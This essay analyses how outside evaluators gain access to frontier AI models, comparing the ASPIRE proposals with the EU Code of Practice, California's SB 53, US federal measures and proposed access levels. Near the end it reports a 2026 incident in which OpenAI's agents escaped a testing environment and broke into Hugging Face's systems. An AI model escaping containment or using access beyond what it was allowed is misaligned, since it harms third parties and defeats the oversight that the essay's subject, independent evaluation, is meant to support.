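The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, presents the industry's view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The report describes how the Forum's members use outside evaluators "where appropriate". It says that outsiders can confirm a company's tests, apply different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. It accepts that they may find risks internal teams have missed. However, it leaves developers to decide when to involve outsiders and how much to show them, depending on the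 model, its risks and the evaluators' qualifications.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessments can complement the work of internal teams but not replace it, because those teams know their systems and how they developed them. It says evaluators should receive only the minimum information necessary, to protect trade secrets, training data and model weights, and should first show that they can keep it secure. It also says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that their results are hard to compare without common technical standards. The Forum adds that repeating a company's tests can take a lot of time and computing power, and that exact repetition may be impossible because models do not always give the same answer.

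Security is the strongest of these arguments, and ASPIRE's proposal for structured access also rests on it. It justifies limits on who can copy or remove material, but not company control over the choice of evaluators or their conclusions. Internal knowledge is a good reason for staff to help evaluators, but not for the company to control the report. The shortage of qualified evaluators might justify introducing scrutiny gradually, but companies could use it as a permanent excuse for delay if they alone decide who is qualified.

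Raji and colleagues had already rejected trade secrecy as a reason to keep auditors out, since other industries give auditors privileged access and still protect sensitive information. They cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition systems through a special interface so that companies do not have to give up their models. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where designated teams examine confidential material but take no part in decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict of interest. They acknowledge that privacy law and export controls may still prevent certain people from seeing certain data, and that an auditor who works for rival developers could pass information between them.

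The Forum lists funding and ways of sharing findings among the issues that still need work. Both are central to the dispute about independence, because an evaluator with excellent access may still depend on the company for income or permission to publish.

### Who decides what becomes public?

By autumn 2026 the largest companies were offering more access. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said they would welcome outside evaluators into their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that a September letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions the companies should meet first. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that both companies were expanding their work with evaluators, amid questions about the evaluators' independence and the state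 of the science.

In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned that findings could reveal trade secrets. Companies can seek this control without suppressing findings, and some of their concern may be justified. But the report shows that greater access does not guarantee independence. If a company can decide what evaluators publish, their work may help it fix problems while the public learns little about those problems.

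One solution is to let companies protect technical details but not decide what the evaluator concludes. METR has tried part of this. According to Brundage and colleagues, it read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Raji and colleagues propose a register of all audit reports, with summaries available to the public or to vetted readers. The register would prevent companies from hiding bad results.

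Manheim and colleagues accept that evaluators who work inside a company may have to sign confidentiality agreements, and they see advantages in close access to its engineers. But they insist that the agreements be public, so that readers know what an auditor may not say. They also want auditors to report serious safety failures even if the company fixes them before release. Many late repairs may be a sign of a careless development process, which a report on only the finished version would not show.

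Auditors can rarely win such terms alone, because a company can turn to a less demanding auditor. Manheim and colleagues give this as one reason for an AI audit standards board. They consider external audits better than internal ones, but credible only if the audited companies do not set the standards. Before the Forum published its 2025 report, they praised the Forum for trying to ensure that standards exist, but warned that it could leave the industry in control of them. They also think one-off standards would soon be out of date, since ChatGPT's underlying model changed and images were added within a year.

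Their board would update its standards continually, as similar bodies do in accounting. Companies would take part alongside auditors, regulators and the public. Participants who do not depend on the companies could press for more openness than an individual auditor can. Raji and colleagues suggest a different board, which would supervise auditors and discipline those who break the rules. The two boards could work together, one setting the standards and the other enforcing them.

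Manheim and colleagues concede that a standards board would not by itself prevent industry from gaining too much influence over regulation. They leave its funding and structure to a coalition that includes AI companies, so the board itself could lack independence. The board would also need support from governments or major customers, because companies could otherwise refuse to be audited on its terms.

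## Which of its recommendations appear in law and policy?

Several policies that resemble ASPIRE came before it, including the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, the White House commitments on red-teaming and the European Parliament's proposal to involve independent experts. Anderljung and colleagues cite all three, so their paper cannot have inspired these policies. The earlier policies may have inspired later ones that resemble ASPIRE.

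The closest later match to the ASPIRE proposals is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes it as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. In September 2025, California passed a binding law on frontier AI, SB 53, but it mainly requires companies to publish information. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework for government access to new models.

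| ASPIRE recommendation | Closest later provision | Does it bind companies? | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to give qualified outsiders access | EU Code: independent evaluators test the most advanced models, with two exemptions | Only those that sign | The European Parliament's 2023 proposal |
| Safe harbours | EU Code: no retaliation against evaluators who follow certain rules | Only those that sign | Vulnerability disclosure in computer security |
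| Standards of independence | EU Code: a definition of an independent evaluator | Only those that sign | The 2022 work by Raji and colleagues |
| At least six months of testing | No close match; 20 business days in the EU Code, up to 30 days in the US order | Only those that sign the Code; the US framework is voluntary | – |
| Government expertise | Testing by AISI and CAISI | No, companies choose to take part | The UK Taskforce |

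All of these matches are resemblances. Laws and codes rarely cite research papers, so the lack of a citation does not rule out influence, but most of the matches have an earlier or closer source.

### A duty to give outsiders access

The Code's chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted it on the assumption that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model before it goes on the EU market, in addition to the company's own tests. There are two exemptions:

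- The new model is about as safe as a suitable earlier one, or safer, judging by its benchmark scores and any known differences in abilities and safeguards.
- The company cannot find qualified evaluators, even after an early search such as a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

ASPIRE proposes an accreditation scheme for evaluators. The Code instead lists criteria, such as expertise and good information security, and leaves the company to apply them. A company that applied them too strictly could therefore find no suitable evaluator and use the second exemption, although the EU's AI Office can ask for records of the company's key decisions.

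After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also let the evaluators read the model's chain of thought, if it has one. The first exemption applies here too.

A company that does not sign the Code of Practice can comply with the AI Act in another way. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025. The Commission's power to demand information, obtain access to models or have them recalled was due to follow a year later.

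Anderljung was one of the nine chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code, so ASPIRE may have had some influence. But the *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, matches the Code more closely. It recommended that the Code require third-party assessments by default and exempt a company only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. This is nearly the same as the Code's rule, which sets the period at twenty business days, and ASPIRE contains nothing like it. Outside testing was also in the Code from the first draft. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes a clause on "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment".

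California's SB 53 is binding, but it does not require companies to give outside evaluators access. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A company that involved no outside evaluators could comply by reporting that.

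The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that went further, with amendments requiring annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. The committee took the idea from a working group that the governor had convened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists Anderljung among many reviewers of the group's draft, but a reviewer is not necessarily the source of a recommendation. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, had also included third-party auditing.

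The final version of SB 53 does not require audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

At the federal level, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, addressed external scrutiny in two reports that do not bind companies. Its 2024 report on AI accountability concludes, in the chapter *Independent Evaluations* (NTIA, 2024), that companies' assessments of themselves are unlikely to be sufficient. The chapter's notes do not name ASPIRE. They mostly cite public comments, but also cite *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, an earlier 2023 paper that Anderljung co-wrote.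 NTIA's separate report on models with openly available weights recommends that the government aim to give independent researchers access to certain closed models.

### How much access is "appropriate"?

Under the Code, companies commit to giving evaluators "adequate access" to a model, including its internals and its least restricted version "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. A company and an evaluator could easily disagree about what access is appropriate for a particular model.

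Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make the phrase concrete in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They propose three access levels, one for each kind of method in the definition. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

- **AL1 (best practice).** Evaluators have black-box access, including to versions from different points in training and to a version without training to refuse harmful requests. They can read the chain of thought and switch safety filters on and off. The company describes its safeguards and outlines the training data. Evaluators have at least 20 business days.
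- **AL2 (state of the art).** Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on their own data, change how it selects words and see the probabilities behind its output. The company explains how it ran its own tests. The minimum time stays the same.
- **AL3 (more innovative).** Evaluators have white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full reports and transcripts of internal tests. They have more than 20 business days.

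Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for significant jumps in capability. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" because interfaces, secure computing environments and confidentiality agreements can limit the risk of leaks. As far as they knew in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model.

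The items on ASPIRE's access list are spread across all three of Charnock and colleagues' access levels. Evaluators get a version of the model without safeguards at AL1, fine-tuning and output probabilities at AL2, and model internals at AL3. They also learn more about the deployed system at each level, but get no further detail on the training data until AL3. Two items on ASPIRE's list have no real equivalent at any level, so even an evaluator with AL3 access would have less than ASPIRE recommends. One is third-party data on a model's effects in the world, which Charnock and colleagues had less reason to include because they were writing about tests for dangerous capabilities. The other is access to whole model families and to older models after newer ones replace them.

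Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code, but the Code's first recital suggests that this may often be too low. It says that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Under their scheme, that would make AL2 the usual minimum. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that using best practice does not guarantee compliance. They also had to infer current practice from public information, so companies may already give some evaluators more access than the levels assume.

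Their references include Bucknall and Trager's 2023 report on structured access but not ASPIRE, so the 2023 report is the likelier source of any shared ideas. Bucknall and Soder, both ASPIRE co-authors, also commented on the draft.

### Safe harbours and open-ended testing

The Code contains a safe harbour for the independent evaluators who examine a model after its release. Signatories promise not to take legal or technical action against them for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not:

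- deliberately disrupt the service without permission
- deliberately misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law
- deliberately create a significant risk to public safety
- use their findings to threaten anyone
- ignore the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The company cannot use this procedure to delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the findings would make the risk worse. The promise appears in the rules on evaluators given access by the company, so it may not help a researcher who investigates without permission. ASPIRE recommended protection for good-faith scrutiny more generally.

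The conditions closely follow practice in computer security, where researchers privately report a flaw and give the company time to fix it before they publish. This practice is a more likely model than ASPIRE, which recommends safe harbours but sets no terms for them. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but its transparency rules don't give outside evaluators similar protection.

The Code also requires model evaluations to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of what a model can do. This is very close to ASPIRE's advice to "break" and "stretch" models, but the rule applies to a company's evaluations as a whole, so the company's own staff could do most of this testing.

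### Standards of independence

Under the Code's safety chapter, an independent evaluator must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies must protect the evaluator's freedom to reach conclusions without the company's control. Signatories need permission to store or analyse evaluators' tests before release, and to train their models on those tests after release.

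The Code only partly addresses ASPIRE's four decisions. The company still chooses the evaluators and may apparently pay them, and the Code does not specify how much income from one company makes an evaluator dependent on it. The company also initially decides how much access is adequate. The 30-day limit on delaying publication appears only in the rules for testing after release, and evaluators who need to see confidential information to test a model before release must agree to protect it. A company could therefore have more control over publication before release, when a warning would be most useful.

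The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose their arrangements with outside assessors, but not to change them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have had to disclose how long assessors had access before release, whether they were independent, and what limits they faced on testing or on speaking to the public and officials. The final law only requires developers to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved.

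An incident in 2026 shows how much this leaves to the companies. OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. The incident did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty because the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, with most categories requiring death, injury or other catastrophic harm.

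### Time for testing

None of these instruments comes close to ASPIRE's minimum of six months, which is more than six times as long as 20 business days. The Code gives 20 business days or more as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. The comparison is not exact, because the Code's figure is for an evaluation team's work, while ASPIRE's covers the whole period before release and could include the work of several teams.

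Even 20 days would be an improvement on recent practice. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and knew of no frontier company that had allowed more than 20 business days. They explain that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But longer periods can delay a release, and the company may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer describe the version it sells. Such changes would be a bigger problem over six months, unless the company stopped making them or evaluators tested each new version.

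The US executive order offers even less certainty. Its voluntary framework gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). ASPIRE calls for at least six months.

### Government expertise and government access

The UK's Taskforce began providing government expertise before ASPIRE recommended it. The Taskforce's successor, the UK AI Security Institute, argues that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests.

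The EU has had more difficulty building this expertise. When the Code was published, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for its safety chapter issued a statement urging the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They recommended recruiting as the UK institute does, with higher pay, faster hiring and direct approaches to leading specialists. Anderljung, an ASPIRE author, was one of the vice-chairs, but the statement does not mention the paper.

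ASPIRE counts government agencies as outsiders, so official tests under the US order could be one part of the broader external scrutiny it describes. But letting officials test a model does not open it to academics or non-profits, and officials may keep the results from the users and civil society groups that ASPIRE's proposals were also meant to inform.

The US framework has drawn criticism for its secrecy. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* argues that a proper governance process needs published thresholds, time limits and clear outcomes. It cites export controls, for which the government published the technical limits companies had to observe but kept its assessment methods classified. The government could use the same approach here, disclosing which models it reviews without revealing how it tests for weapons risks.

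On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. This power lets the government change the decisions that ASPIRE's proposed scrutiny was meant to influence, but without published findings, outsiders cannot judge whether the government has good reasons for using it.

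### Proposals still under discussion

Future federal law could replace the state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes an OpenAI blueprint that proposes writing SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then barring states from setting their own rules. The blueprint would also strengthen CAISI. If Congress overrode state rules and copied SB 53 without adding an audit duty, the law's weakness on verification would apply nationwide, and California could no longer fix it.

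In Congress, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have drafted a bipartisan Great American AI Act, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was introduced in the House in July 2026. According to Goyal and colleagues, some federal bills would require audits of frontier AI companies. An audit requirement would come closer to ASPIRE's first recommendation than SB 53 does, if the auditors also had a right to sufficient access.

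In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Many other proposals besides ASPIRE also call for independent checks. How closely the compact resembles ASPIRE would depend on who chooses the checkers, what they can see and whether they can publish their findings.
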